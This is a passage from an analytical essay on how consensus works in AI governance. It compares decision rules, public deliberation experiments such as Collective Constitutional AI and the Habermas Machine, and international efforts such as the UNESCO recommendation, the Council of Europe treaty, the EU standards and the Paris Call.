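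The philosopher John Rawls used the term overlapping consensus for agreement on political principles among citizens who accept them for different reasons, each drawn from their own religion or philosophy. In the example, a bank might support the rule to protect deposits, a privacy group because hackers expose personal data, and a safety group because it fears what later models will do. Rawls distinguished this from a truce, which each side would break if it became strong enough. An American and Chinese agreement to limit AI might well begin as a truce, and would then depend much more on verification than on shared values.

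### What any consensus system has to settle

The definitions leave out much that the ten parties need to know, including who decides which parties take part. If most of the supporters are banks, inviting fewer banks and more developers could reverse the balance. The internet engineers let anyone take part, and Resnick notes that they could hardly hold a proper vote, because nobody can say who the members are. The Global Partnership on AI, a forum of governments that merged with the OECD's work on AI in 2024, is much more closed. Sengupta (2026), in *AI Governance, Safety and Infrastructure*, reports that a new country can join only if the existing members approve by consensus. A small group can agree more easily, but the people it leaves out have little reason to accept the result.

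Somebody also has to choose which question to put to the group. Resnick describes a chair who asks whether everyone is happy with format A, hears objections, then asks about format B and hears even more. Asking whether anyone cannot live with A would work better, because it separates real problems from preferences. Whoever sets the agenda can also keep harder questions off it. The ten parties might agree on testing before release only because nobody let them discuss whether developers should build such a model.

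The group then needs a test for objections and someone to apply it. ANSI's *1.7 Consensus Vote*, a rule for American standards bodies, requires members who vote against a proposal to give reasons and, if possible, suggest a change that would satisfy them. In talks on environmental treaties, the presiding officer decides whether consensus exists from a subjective sense of the meeting, according to InforMEA, a reference site on those treaties. Officers and participants can disagree about whether there was consensus. UNCITRAL's report of its 1973 session recorded a decision on commercial arbitration as unanimous, but African governments later replied that there had been no consensus on one paragraph because their representatives had expressed reservations about it.

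People can also stop objecting without agreeing. Resnick warns that people who give up because they are tired have not joined a consensus, and neither have two sides that each drop a sound objection in return for the other doing the same. In both cases, the problems they raised remain unresolved. A small charity that faces several companies' lawyers over months of meetings could easily give up this way. The internet engineers partly remedy this by letting anyone appeal if they think the chair has judged wrongly.

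The parties also need a plan for deadlock. UNCITRAL decided in 1968 to vote when consensus failed, but by 2007 it had held only one formal vote, on whether to reopen a decision about moving its secretariat. When it could not agree on parts of a draft convention in the 1970s, it put them in square brackets and left them to a later conference. The rules of the final Arms Trade Treaty conference in 2013 required consensus, so the conference failed when Iran, North Korea and Syria objected. A few days later the UN General Assembly adopted the treaty by 154 votes to 3, as *What is the Meaning of "Consensus" in International Decision Making?* recounts.

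What happens while the parties disagree can matter more than the definition of consensus, because it determines whether a veto favours release or caution. If ten parties, including the developer, each have a veto and there is no rule until they all agree, the developer can release its model in the meantime, so it gains from refusing. If the model has to stay unreleased until all ten agree that it is safe, any of the other nine can block its release.

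Finally, agreement doesn't create a legal duty by itself. The UN's lawyers hold that a decision adopted by consensus is no more or less binding than one adopted by vote. According to *How Decisions are Made at the UN*, a United Nations guide for people who run student simulations, the General Assembly adopts roughly 80% of its resolutions by consensus, but they are still only recommendations. The UN argues that governments are more likely to carry out a text they helped to agree by consensus. This is plausible, but developers are not members of the UN. Somebody has to turn the text into a statute, a licence condition or a contract before a court can enforce it against them.

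### How company, national and global procedures compare

Existing procedures settle these points in very different ways.

| | Anthropic's scaling policy | California's SB 53 | A UN General Assembly resolution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who takes part in the decision | Managers and the board, after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elected legislators and the governor | 193 governments |
| Who starts the process | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer | Legislators | Governments, under an agenda item |
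| Which objection is enough | The board's; the trust has no veto over changes | A majority's, or the governor's | Any government's ends the consensus, but not the resolution |
| What happens in deadlock | The old policy stays | The old law stays | A vote |
| How agreement becomes a duty | Company rules; state laws let officials sue over breaches | The statute binds developers | Governments have to pass their own laws |

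Anthropic's procedure does not require consensus among the people its models affect. Users, other companies and foreign governments have no part in the decision. An agreement among companies, such as the White House accord, extends participation only to the firms that choose to sign it.

Legislatures can act without consensus, so they can impose a duty on a developer that objects. They sometimes come close to consensus anyway, as when no member of the Illinois House voted against the state's audit law. Consensus rules matter more if a legislature leaves technical details to a standards body. Developers would be an important interest under the ISO definition, so they could keep a demanding test out of the standard by objecting long enough. The legislature could prevent this by deciding in advance which test applies if the standards body fails to agree.

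At the UN, a majority can adopt a resolution on AI over American or Chinese objections, but it can't make either country obey. A consensus text would probably influence them more, although they could remove whatever they disliked before agreeing to it.

### The Last Vote: a veto for high-risk uses

Sahoo and Chhawacharia (2025), in *The Last Vote*, propose a system with many more parties. They object to "expertocracy", in which technical experts decide and everyone else has only a symbolic say. Seven groups would take part because each knows things the others do not: technical practitioners, academic researchers, democratic representatives, civil society organisations, industry, affected communities and international partners. People affected by an AI system, for example, may have experienced harms that an audit would miss.

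The groups would have more power over riskier uses of AI. For low-risk uses, officials would hold hearings and invite public comments. Medium-risk uses would require citizen panels and workshops. For high-risk uses, the groups would make binding decisions together, with veto rights and a way to appeal. Sahoo and Chhawacharia would first assess uses such as automated political advertising and chatbots aimed at voters.

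A severity score between 0 and 1 would help determine how risky a use is. In its simplest form, the score is a weighted average of four ratings: the harm to democracy, how easily somebody could exploit the system, how widely others could repeat the harm, and how many people it would reach. Suppose a chatbot that advises voters gets 0.9 for harm and 0.5 for each of the other three. A group that puts 80% of the weight on harm would score it at 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. A group that puts only 10% of the weight on harm would score it at 0.1 × 0.9 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.54. A safety committee could demand design changes above 0.6 and temporarily suspend the chatbot above 0.8, so it could do both under the first group's score and neither under the second's.

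The groups could therefore agree on all the facts and still reach opposite conclusions. Sahoo and Chhawacharia would combine the groups' weights with a formula that gives extra influence for expertise and for being directly affected. They acknowledge that this is a political choice, and whoever sets the formula's adjustments would have a lot of power.

The proposal is unclear about who could block what. Its main description gives veto rights to "stakeholder groups". If that includes all seven, industry also has a veto, and companies might use it to block a restriction on a chatbot rather than its release. The details on enforcement give affected communities a much weaker right. A community could petition for an independent review, a committee would have to reconsider, and the company would have to show that it had reduced the risk. The committee could still let the company go ahead, so the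 community would have a strong right to a hearing but no veto.

The deadlock rule gives these communities more power. The groups would first have to explain why they disagree and check how much different weights change the score. If they still could not agree, the most protective assessment from the directly affected communities would prevail. This is closer to a real veto, but it gives those communities little reason to compromise, since they get their way if talks fail.

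The choice of who represents them then matters a great deal. Sahoo and Chhawacharia acknowledge that they lack a clear method for identifying legitimate representatives. This is especially hard for a chatbot that advises voters, because the chatbot affects supporters of every party, and they will disagree about what counts as protection. An election, a lottery and nominations from charities would probably produce different representatives. The seven groups are not quite fixed either, since the method for calculating the score replaces international partners with regulators. People in other countries could lose their only place in the process as a result.

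Nobody has yet tried the system. Sahoo and Chhawacharia would build it up over six years, starting with city governments, and they plan to test the score on past cases such as the Cambridge Analytica scandal. The system suits particular uses of AI better than the release of a frontier model, which has thousands of uses and affects people everywhere. Sahoo and Chhawacharia say that authoritarian countries should not adopt it, so it could not be the basis of an agreement that includes China.

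### Can LLMs help people agree?

In 2023, staff at Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit, tried a more direct way to find out what people can agree on by asking members of the public to write principles for a chatbot. *Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how they recruited 1,002 American adults, chosen to match the population in age, gender, income and region, but left out people who were unfamiliar with generative AI. The participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes on them. The researchers removed duplicates, nonsense, insults and statements that training could not put into effect, which left 275.

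The researchers chose statements by how well both of two opinion groups supported them, rather than by overall popularity. Software sorted the voters into the two groups, and each statement's score was the share of the first group that agreed multiplied by the share of the second. Suppose one group is twice as large as the other. If everyone in the larger group and 60% of the smaller one support a statement, about 87% of all voters agree with it, but it scores only 1 × 0.6 = 0.6. A statement that 86% of each group support has almost the same overall support but scores 0.86 × 0.86 = 0.74. The cut-off was about 0.72, so only the second statement would have qualified. The researchers set the cut-off there to get 95 separate ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's own list of principles.

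*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) criticises this process as a kind of majority rule. The criticism is only partly fair, because a large majority could not get a statement adopted if most of the smaller group rejected it. But the score protects only groups that the software detects. People with a rare disability would probably be spread across both groups, so their objections would hardly change the level of support in either group.

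About half the concepts in the public's principles also appeared in Anthropic's. The public put more emphasis on objectivity and making answers accessible. A model trained on the public's principles showed less social bias than one trained on Anthropic's and did about as well in language and mathematics. This was a research model, and Anthropic had no obligation to use the public's principles in its products.

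#### The Habermas Machine

Google DeepMind researchers presented the Habermas Machine in 2024. They named it after Jürgen Habermas, a philosopher who stressed the role of communication in reaching agreement. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, who include several of its creators, describe how it works:

1. Each member of a small group writes an opinion on a question, such as whether to lower the voting age to 16.
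2. One LLM drafts many possible group statements, and a second predicts how each member would rank them. The system uses these predictions to run a simulated election.
3. The members rank the leading drafts and write criticisms of the winner.
4. The system produces revised statements, and the members vote again.

A round takes about 15 minutes per question. In a large British study, more than 56% of participants preferred the machine's statements to those of human mediators, according to *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026). Groups were less divided afterwards, and the revised statements gave minority views more weight than their share of the group. The researchers got similar results when they repeated the experiment with a representative sample of the British public. The advantage over human mediators is fairly small, and Tessler and colleagues think the system's speed and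 its potential to serve large groups are more important. The statements had no legal effect.

*Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* also discusses an objection from Volpe, who argues that a system built to maximise agreement may conflict with people's freedom to reason together. On Volpe's reading, Habermas himself did not think deliberation should aim at consensus. Maximising agreement is also risky in practice, because a statement can win support by being vague. Almost everybody could accept that "developers should have adequate safeguards", but a developer couldn't use that statement to decide when to withhold a model.

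The designers also decide what kind of agreement the machine is built to find. For an earlier version, researchers explored one rule that counted everyone's preferences equally and another that counted only those of the most dissatisfied member. The second rule comes close to requiring unanimity. Participants who see only the final statement could not tell which rule produced it.

#### Later consultations

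Later projects have asked the public about AI itself. OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) reports on a survey about how the company's models should behave. *People Shaping AI*, from Stanford's Deliberative Democracy Lab, describes a forum with six companies on AI agents, and EPFL AI Center's *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (2026) covers an assembly in French-speaking Switzerland.

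| Project | Participants | Procedure | Result | Did it bind anyone? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI survey, published August 2025 | About 1,000 people in 19 countries | Ranked four answers to each sensitive prompt and explained their choices | About 80% agreement with OpenAI's written rules | No; OpenAI chose which changes to make |
| Industry-Wide Forum, November 2025 | 503 people in the US and India | Received balanced briefings, questioned experts and talked in small groups | Support for agents in low-risk tasks; caution about medical and financial ones | No |
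| Swiss assembly, November 2025 | 40 randomly selected citizens, plus a survey of 734 residents | Deliberated and wrote proposals | 20 proposals, centred on privacy, transparency and human control | No; meant as guidance for policymakers |

The 80% figure in OpenAI's survey depends partly on how an AI model interpreted the company's rules, which it calls the Model Spec. Participants ranked answers without reading the rules. OpenAI then had the model rank the same answers according to the rules and compared the two sets of rankings. Most of the differences concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. People are likely to care a great deal about the rules on these subjects.

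OpenAI's staff turned the disagreements into proposed changes, then adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. They did not check the final wording with the participants. OpenAI also said changes to its highest-level rules were less likely to succeed, so the public had least influence over the rules that matter most. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* still describes such exercises as a way to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves.

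The companies in the Stanford forum were Cohere, DoorDash, Meta, Microsoft, Oracle and PayPal. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google did not take part. Participants became more willing to let agents handle risky tasks if a person had to approve the final step. Meta's *2025 Industry-Wide Forum on AI Agents* calls the forum a "public consultation" and contains no promise to follow its findings. The Swiss organisers likewise present their report, EPFL AI Center's *Citizen's Assembly on AI*, as a "compass" for policymakers and civil society.

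All these methods take up people's time. *Habermolt* (2026) points out that an AI mediator can process thousands of opinions, but participants still have to read, write and come back as the discussion develops. It proposes giving each person an AI representative that deliberates on their behalf. This would allow many more people to take part, but a representative might misjudge what its user thinks, and a user who has not followed the discussion would struggle to notice the mistake and object. If the same few developers supplied the representatives, they would also gain influence over both sides of a debate about their own regulation.

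In July 2026, Citizens' Track on AI, a campaign to make citizen assemblies part of international AI governance, published recommendations for the next UN Global Dialogue. More assemblies would not by themselves oblige anyone to act on the results. As a modest step, companies and governments could promise in advance to answer every proposal publicly, with reasons, by a fixed date. Internet engineers already have to answer objectors this way when they overrule them. A developer would still make the final decision but could no longer quietly ignore an awkward proposal.

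### Four letters about the same worry

Even people who want stronger oversight of AI agree more easily on the problem than on the remedy. *Converging Concerns, Diverging Approaches* (Pielemeier, 2026) compares four recent open letters. Pielemeier directs the Global Network Initiative, which helped to organise the last of them.

- *Pacing the Frontier* (July) has the signatures of 1,386 employees of frontier AI companies. They asked the US government to help buy time to address new risks and strengthen oversight.
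- *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (September) has more than 200 signatures from academics, civil society and evaluators. They want the conditions for credible evaluation to become more standardised and enforceable.
- *Trust Needs Evidence* (October) has 141 signatories from universities, civil society, companies and governments, who set out principles for independent evaluation and want results that are comparable between countries.
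- *Centering Human Rights in AI Governance* (October) has 84 signatories, mostly academics, civil society groups and technical experts from outside the rich countries. They called on everyone involved to make AI governance more inclusive and centred on rights.

All four letters respond at least partly to the speed of AI development and treat independent oversight as essential. Three also call for shared standards. But the organisers worked separately and had different priorities, and few people signed more than one letter. Pielemeier sees this as a serious lack of coordination.

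It probably also reflects disagreement about what oversight is for. The employees want it as part of an effort to gain time, and the evaluators want proper conditions for their work. The human rights signatories are also concerned about social and economic inequality. A developer could satisfy much of the September letter by giving evaluators full access to test a model's hacking skills, while doing almost nothing about inequality. The letters also differ on who should act, since the employees addressed one government and the human rights signatories addressed everybody.

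An overlapping consensus might still be possible. All four groups could, for different reasons, support a law that guaranteed independent evaluators access to frontier models. They would then have to agree on what the evaluators examine and whether a release must wait for the results. If Congress passed the law, most signatories of the human rights letter would have no vote on either point.

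## What does consensus cost, and when is it worth the price?

The groups behind the four letters could probably agree on a law about access for evaluators if they negotiated for long enough. Meanwhile, developers would keep releasing models, and each group might want a weaker text in return for its support. One group would finish sooner if it wrote the law alone, but the others would have to accept its choices.

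### Two costs that move in opposite directions

The economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock analysed this trade-off in *The Calculus of Consent* (1962). In the chapter "A Generalized Economic Theory of Constitutions", available on Econlib, they imagine a person who must choose a group's decision rule without knowing who will win later disputes.

That person faces two costs. External costs come from decisions that others make against the person's interests. They fall as more members have to agree, and reach zero under unanimity, because the person can veto anything harmful. Decision costs are the time and effort of reaching agreement, plus the value of good bargains the group fails to make. They rise with every extra member who has to agree, very steeply near unanimity. The best rule has the lowest total of the two costs. In Econlib's *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a later chapter of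 the book, Buchanan and Tullock argue that decision costs are the only rational economic reason to accept anything less than unanimity.

Suppose k out of ten parties must agree. Let the expected cost of being outvoted be 10(10 − k) and the cost of deciding be k². These numbers are invented to illustrate the model.

| Parties that must agree (k) | Cost of being outvoted | Cost of deciding | Total | Total if being outvoted costs twice as much | Total if deciding costs twice as much |
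|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90 | 1 | 91 | 181 | 92 |
| 3 | 70 | 9 | 79 | 149 | 88 |
| 5 | 50 | 25 | 75 | 125 | 100 |
| 7 | 30 | 49 | 79 | 109 | 128 |
| 10 | 0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 200 |

With the original costs, the group should require five parties to agree, for a total cost of 75. Unanimity would cost 100. If the cost of being outvoted doubles, unanimity has the lowest total, still 100, compared with 101 for requiring nine parties. If the cost of deciding doubles instead, perhaps because the danger grows while the parties talk, the group should act once two or three agree.

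Buchanan and Tullock expected people to insist on near-unanimity for decisions that could take away their existing rights, especially property rights. They would accept a less demanding rule for ordinary public services, such as clearing mosquito breeding sites. By the same reasoning, a government would want a veto over a treaty that let foreign inspectors close its data centres, but it would lose little if other governments outvoted it on the layout of an incident report form.

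Nobody has measured these costs for AI, and they differ from one party to another. A developer may worry most about an expensive rule, while a hospital patient worries about an accident before any rule exists. The two could accept the same model and still want different voting rules. The patient is also probably not one of the ten parties, so the ten may not count much of the harm from delay.

### What vetoes do to the odds

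If each party has a 95% chance of accepting a proposal, whatever the others do, the chance that two parties both accept is 0.95 × 0.95, or about 90%. For ten parties it is 0.95^10, about 60%. For the 193 members of the United Nations it is 0.95^193, about 0.005%, or one in 20,000. Each member would have to be about 99.6% likely to accept for there to be an even chance that all 193 do.

Requiring only nine of the ten parties to agree, instead of all ten, raises the chance of success from 60% to 91%.

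The UN General Assembly adopts most of its resolutions by consensus, although by this arithmetic it should almost never agree. The calculation fails because governments do not decide independently. They look at the same evidence, follow their allies and dislike objecting alone. Negotiators also rewrite a text until the objections stop, so the final text may be very different from the original proposal.

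Parties that gain from a rule can also win the consent of those that lose by compensating them. Suppose a rule would benefit nine parties by 3 points each and leave the tenth 9 points worse off. The nine gain 27 points, so they can give the tenth 10 and still keep 17. Economists call this a side payment. In AI negotiations, it could be advanced chips, access to a model or help building data centres.

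Side payments can also make agreement harder. The tenth party knows that the rule is worth 27 to the others and can hold out for nearly all of it. If two parties do this and each demands 15, there is no deal, although everyone could have gained from one. Buchanan and Tullock explain that under unanimity each party has a monopoly on something essential, its own consent, and so has a reason to hold out. Under a looser rule, the others can seek consent from somebody else.

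Even a party with a veto can come under pressure. Hovi and Sprinz, in *The Limits of the Law of the Least Ambitious Program*, describe European negotiations in the 1980s over pollution from large combustion plants, in which Britain was the most reluctant government. The other governments compensated Britain's allies until Britain stood alone, and it then gave way.

### Does the least willing party decide?

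Writing about fisheries in 1980, the political scientist Arild Underdal predicted that if everyone important has to agree, and they judge a rule only on its merits, they will adopt no more than the least enthusiastic party accepts. He called this the law of the least ambitious program. For example, if three governments would delay a risky model's release by at most 90, 60 and 10 days, they will agree on 10 days.

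The phrase "on its merits" leaves room for side payments and pressure. Underdal later added that only indispensable parties have a real veto. The Kyoto Protocol on climate change, for example, came into force even though the United States had rejected it. The United States and China are both indispensable to a limit on frontier training, because either could keep training if the other stopped. But other countries could agree to use the same incident form without either of them.

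Hovi and Sprinz cite a database of international environmental agreements that suggests the law could apply widely. Unanimity or consensus made up 47% of the formal decision rules but 79% of those that governments used in practice, so many groups that could vote evidently prefer not to.

But Hovi and Sprinz also show that a veto protects whatever arrangement already exists, which may be strict. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council could have blocked the sanctions on Iraq in 1990. Once the sanctions were in place, lifting them also needed the agreement of all five permanent members, so those that most wanted sanctions had the advantage. The limits in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty would work the same way, which makes the first agreement the hardest to get.

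The order of votes can matter too. Suppose one government wants a 90-day wait before release and another wants 30 days, but both prefer either to no wait. If they vote on 90 days first, the government that wants 30 can reject it, knowing that the other will then settle for 30. If they vote on 30 days first, the government that wants 90 can reject that and get 90. This assumes that neither can convincingly threaten to walk out. Whoever arranges the agenda may therefore influence the result more than the least willing party.

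### Four attempts to agree on AI

#### UNESCO's recommendation

UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted its Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in November 2021 with the support of 193 countries. *What Does AI Success Look Like?* (Golpayegani, Lasek-Markey and colleagues, 2026) calls it the only international AI document to come from a consensus of all recognised countries. This slightly overstates the consensus, because the United States was not a member of UNESCO at the time.

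UNESCO's member states gave up legal force to reach consensus. UNESCO can also adopt conventions, which bind the countries that ratify them, but governments follow a recommendation voluntarily, and for companies it is only ethical guidance. Underdal's law therefore needs a small extension, because a reluctant government can accept demanding words if nobody can enforce them.

In return, nearly every government now has the same starting point. An official drafting an AI law in a small country can begin with principles that its trading partners have already accepted. That is useful, but it gives the official no power over a foreign developer.

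#### The Council of Europe's convention

The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation with 46 member states that is separate from the EU, wanted a binding treaty on AI. Its members negotiated with the EU and 11 other countries, including the United States, Canada, Japan and Israel, according to *Council of Europe adopts first international treaty on artificial intelligence* (2024) by the advocacy group CAIDP. The talks took about two years. The Berlin think tank GPPi describes a text that combines binding commitments with trade-offs made to reach consensus.

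The most important trade-off was over whether the Council of Europe's AI treaty should cover private companies. Digital Watch's *Convention on AI faces further dilution following deadlock in negotiations* reported that the United States and other observers wanted the treaty to cover only public bodies and to let each country decide whether to add companies. The European Commission insisted on including companies, according to the Global Governance Institute's *The Council of Europe’s draft AI Treaty*. That paper presents this as a choice between a treaty that binds its members more deeply and one that more countries will join.

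The compromise is in Article 3 (Council of the EU, 2024). Each country must apply the treaty to its public authorities and to companies acting for them. It must also "address risks and impacts" from other companies, but it can choose whether to apply the treaty's principles to them or take other suitable measures. A developer that sells a chatbot to the public falls under this looser rule. The law firm Squire Patton Boggs (2024) notes that a country can change its choice at any time, and concludes that the American approach seems to have won.

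The Council of Europe's own Parliamentary Assembly regretted that the treaty "does not cover to an equal extent public and private actors", as CAIDP's *Council of Europe Finalizes Draft AI Treaty* records. A legal analysis, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, used the negotiating documents to show that protections weakened as the talks went on.

The Europeans made these concessions partly to keep the United States involved, and the European Commission (2025) lists it among those that signed on the first day, 5 September 2024. But signing does not make a country a party to the treaty, and Golpayegani and colleagues found that no signatory had ratified it by March 2026. The EU ratified it on 15 May, according to the Council of Europe (2026). The treaty needs five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe member states, and the Dutch Treaty Database's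 *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, with entries up to mid-June, gave no date for its entry into force.

This looks like a bad trade so far. Every country that joins can choose the looser rule on companies, including those that would have accepted a stricter one, while the American signature has not yet created any duties for American developers. The treaty could still prove worthwhile if a later US government ratifies it or the members add stricter rules.

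#### Europe's late technical standards

The EU's AI Act sets general requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications, and leaves many of the details to technical standards. The law presumes that a company meets a requirement if it follows the official standard for it. In 2023 the European Commission asked two standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write these standards by April 2025. They work by consensus among national delegations, and they missed the deadline.

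In October 2025, the European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC reduced the role of consensus to save time. Small groups of experts would finish the most delayed drafts, and a standard that did well in its public consultation and first vote could skip the final vote. A month later, the European Commission proposed postponing the AI Act's high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and gave the missing standards as a reason.

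People applying for jobs would wait longer for legal protection because committees had not agreed on technical details. The extra time could produce standards that engineers in many countries understand and companies can follow. It is hard to know how much of the delay came from seeking consensus, because the subject was new, few experts knew it well, and any method would have taken some time.

The Act lets the Commission break a deadlock by writing common specifications itself if the standards organisations fail to deliver. A fallback like this puts little pressure on negotiators if they expect the authorities to extend the deadline instead.

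#### The Paris Call

On 9 November 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted talks with about 50 participants that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. It was an agreement among those willing to sign, so no absent country could veto it. *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part but the United States did not sign. China, Google and Meta did not sign either.

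The list of signatories changed within a day. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six countries and ten companies and invited others to join. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) then named nine countries, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom, but only nine companies, leaving out Sakana AI. The Dutch version and the Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) also include verification among the subjects of consensus, while the Canadian version does not. The difference may be only editorial, but verification is one of the hardest subjects in any agreement on AI.

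Developers made one fairly strong promise, to build mechanisms that can shut down any model under their control, including during training and internal use. None of the three US state laws on frontier safety requires this. The signatories also agreed to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. Outsiders will easily see whether the repository exists.

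The other promises are much weaker. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and in line with "existing practices and arrangements", so a company that gives evaluators little access today could argue that it need not give more. The signatories will explore whether a cooperation mechanism for serious incidents "would help". Stanciuc notes that the signatories set no shared limits on risk, and CeSIA, the French safety group, complained that the declaration lacks teeth.

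The Paris Call has few members and is still shallow, so the trade-off between depth and breadth cannot fully explain this vagueness. A better explanation is that the companies also signed it. Leaving out reluctant governments does not produce a strict rule if the firms that would have to follow it must also agree to the wording.

### Consulting many people but letting few decide

The EU used a different method for its code of practice on general-purpose AI. Its AI Office appointed 13 independent experts as chairs and vice-chairs of four working groups, and these experts wrote the text. Nearly 1,000 people and organisations, including developers, academics and civil society groups, commented on successive drafts, but none had a veto. The Commission and the member states then judged whether the code was adequate.

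The experts published three drafts between November 2024 and March 2025 and the final code on 10 July 2025, about ten weeks after the legal deadline. The standards organisations had worked for much longer and still had not finished their standards. The comparison is not entirely fair, because the code covers a few large developers while the standards have to work for thousands of products. Still, the experts could settle an argument by choosing the wording themselves, while a standards committee had to keep looking for wording that its members would accept.

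The resulting code was more specific than most agreed texts on AI. It gives developers a fixed number of days to report each kind of serious incident, whereas the Paris Call has no deadlines. Meta refused to sign the code, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Under a unanimity rule, either company could have stopped it or demanded changes. The code went ahead without unanimity, and both companies still have to comply with the AI Act.

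This method gives a few people a lot of power. Nobody elected the 13 experts, and participants could not force them to answer an objection. Civil society groups also complained that model developers got separate workshops with the chairs. The drafters could have reduced these problems, without giving anyone a veto, by publishing a reasoned reply to each major objection, as the internet's engineers do.

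### Are agreed rules better obeyed?

Defenders of consensus reply that a strict rule does little good if people ignore it. A government that helped write a rule may feel bound by it and can defend it at home. People may also see a rule as more legitimate if they had a fair say in it, even when they dislike the result.

A laboratory experiment by Pedro Dal Bó, Andrew Foster and Louis Putterman, published in 2010, supports part of this. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma and then voted on whether to change the payoffs to encourage cooperation. Sometimes a computer ignored the vote and made the choice at random. People cooperated more under the new payoffs when their own group had chosen them than when the computer had.

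However, the participants decided by majority, so the experiment supports letting people take part but not giving each of them a veto. They were also students playing for small sums, and companies competing for billions of dollars may behave differently.

Evidence from treaties is harder to interpret. Governments comply with most of their treaties, but the political scientists George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom argued in 1996 that this is often because the treaties require little more than what the governments would have done anyway. Parties will naturally comply with a rule that the least willing among them shaped to suit itself. To learn whether agreement improves behaviour, researchers would have to compare equally demanding rules.

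There is no sign so far that agreement is enough to make AI companies follow a rule. Companies voluntarily accepted the White House commitments of 2023, yet their average score in Wang and colleagues' study was only a little over half of the maximum. A company can agree to a rule it helped write and still neglect the parts that are expensive to follow.

Consensus is most valuable where nobody can enforce a rule. The EU can fine a developer that never accepted the AI Act, so it can overrule developers who object. No court or police force can make the United States or China limit its AI development, so a treaty between them will last only while both prefer it to a race. Giving each of them a veto does little harm, because either could wreck the agreement anyway. Giving 191 other governments the same veto would greatly delay and weaken the agreement, though they have good reason to want some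 say, since a bad decision would harm them too.

### Alternatives to full agreement

Groups that find consensus too expensive have four main alternatives.

| Method | What happens to a party that objects | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | It loses the vote and has to comply | Works only if members have already agreed to obey the majority |
| Coalition of the willing | It stays outside | The most important parties may be the ones outside |
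| Opt-outs | It joins but is exempt from some rules | Exemptions may cover the activity that matters most |
| General treaty with later protocols | It joins the treaty and can refuse each protocol | The strict rules come late or never |

Majority voting can break a deadlock. In the late 1980s, European governments could not agree on whether small cars should have catalytic converters, which clean exhaust gases. Hovi and Sprinz explain that an ambitious rule became possible once the voting rule changed from unanimity to a majority. The outvoted governments complied because they had already accepted EU law and its courts. The United States and China have no comparable arrangement, and if either were outvoted, it would probably leave the agreement.

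Coalitions can act fastest and can grow, as the Paris Call did within a day, but they can also multiply. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* reported that leaders from more than twenty countries had called on 21 September for stronger human oversight of the most advanced AI, and that France had not signed. Seven weeks later, France hosted its own declaration, which cited the earlier one. Overlapping declarations let governments show concern repeatedly without accepting any new duty. A coalition has more effect if it controls something outsiders want, such as a large market or the supply of chips.

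Opt-outs attract members by letting them avoid the rules they dislike most. The International Whaling Commission can change its hunting rules by a three-quarters majority, but a member that objects in time is exempt. Norway objected to the ban on commercial whaling adopted in 1982 and still hunts whales. The Council of Europe's looser rule on companies has a similar effect. Opt-outs do little harm when an exemption mainly affects the exempt country, but they are dangerous for frontier models because a single exempt developer could cause the accident that everyone else had agreed to prevent.

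Countries can postpone the hardest questions by agreeing on a general treaty first and adding protocols later. A December 2023 draft of the Council of Europe's convention, in Digital Policy Alert's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*, recognised that further instruments might supplement it. This method worked well for the ozone layer. The Vienna Convention of 1985 did little by itself, but its members added the Montreal Protocol, with binding limits on harmful chemicals, two years later. Climate negotiators used the same design in 1992, but they needed five years to write the Kyoto Protocol and more than seven further years to bring it into force.

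Frontier AI changes too quickly for the slower of these timetables. Any fixed limit on computing power soon goes out of date as training methods improve, so a single country that wanted a looser limit could get one by blocking updates to it.

The Montreal Protocol offers a partial remedy. Countries choose whether to join, but a two-thirds majority, which must include most rich and most developing members, can then tighten the limits on chemicals already covered, and the change binds every member. So far, members have agreed on such changes without a vote. The possibility of a vote probably helped, because a country that refused to compromise knew it might lose. The United States and China would be unlikely to let other countries outvote them on AI limits. They might accept a limit that fell automatically each year unless both agreed to stop it. Each could then veto a halt to the reductions,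 so the limit would keep falling if they disagreed.

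## Which decisions belong at which level?

The United States and China would need an arrangement like this only for decisions they have to make together. A government can make many other decisions about AI on its own, and can leave some to developers, cities or schools.

People close to a problem usually know more about it and can act sooner, as a head teacher can when pupils misuse a chatbot. A higher authority can deal with harm that crosses borders and can compel a developer that refuses to cooperate. Legitimacy can be a reason to choose either level, because voters have more influence over a state legislature than over an international body, but a state's choices can also affect people who have no vote there.

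### The case for deciding locally

The EU has turned this trade-off into a legal test called subsidiarity. Outside the areas reserved for it, the EU may act only if member states cannot sufficiently achieve an objective themselves and the EU can achieve it better because of the action's "scale and effects" (European Parliament, *The principle of subsidiarity*). The test aims to have decisions taken as close to the citizen as possible (EUR-Lex, *Principle of subsidiarity*).

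A job should move to a higher level only if the lower level does it badly and the higher level could do it better. Many governments test AI models badly or not at all, but the UN has no testers and no right to enter a developer's offices, so moving testing there would meet only the first condition.

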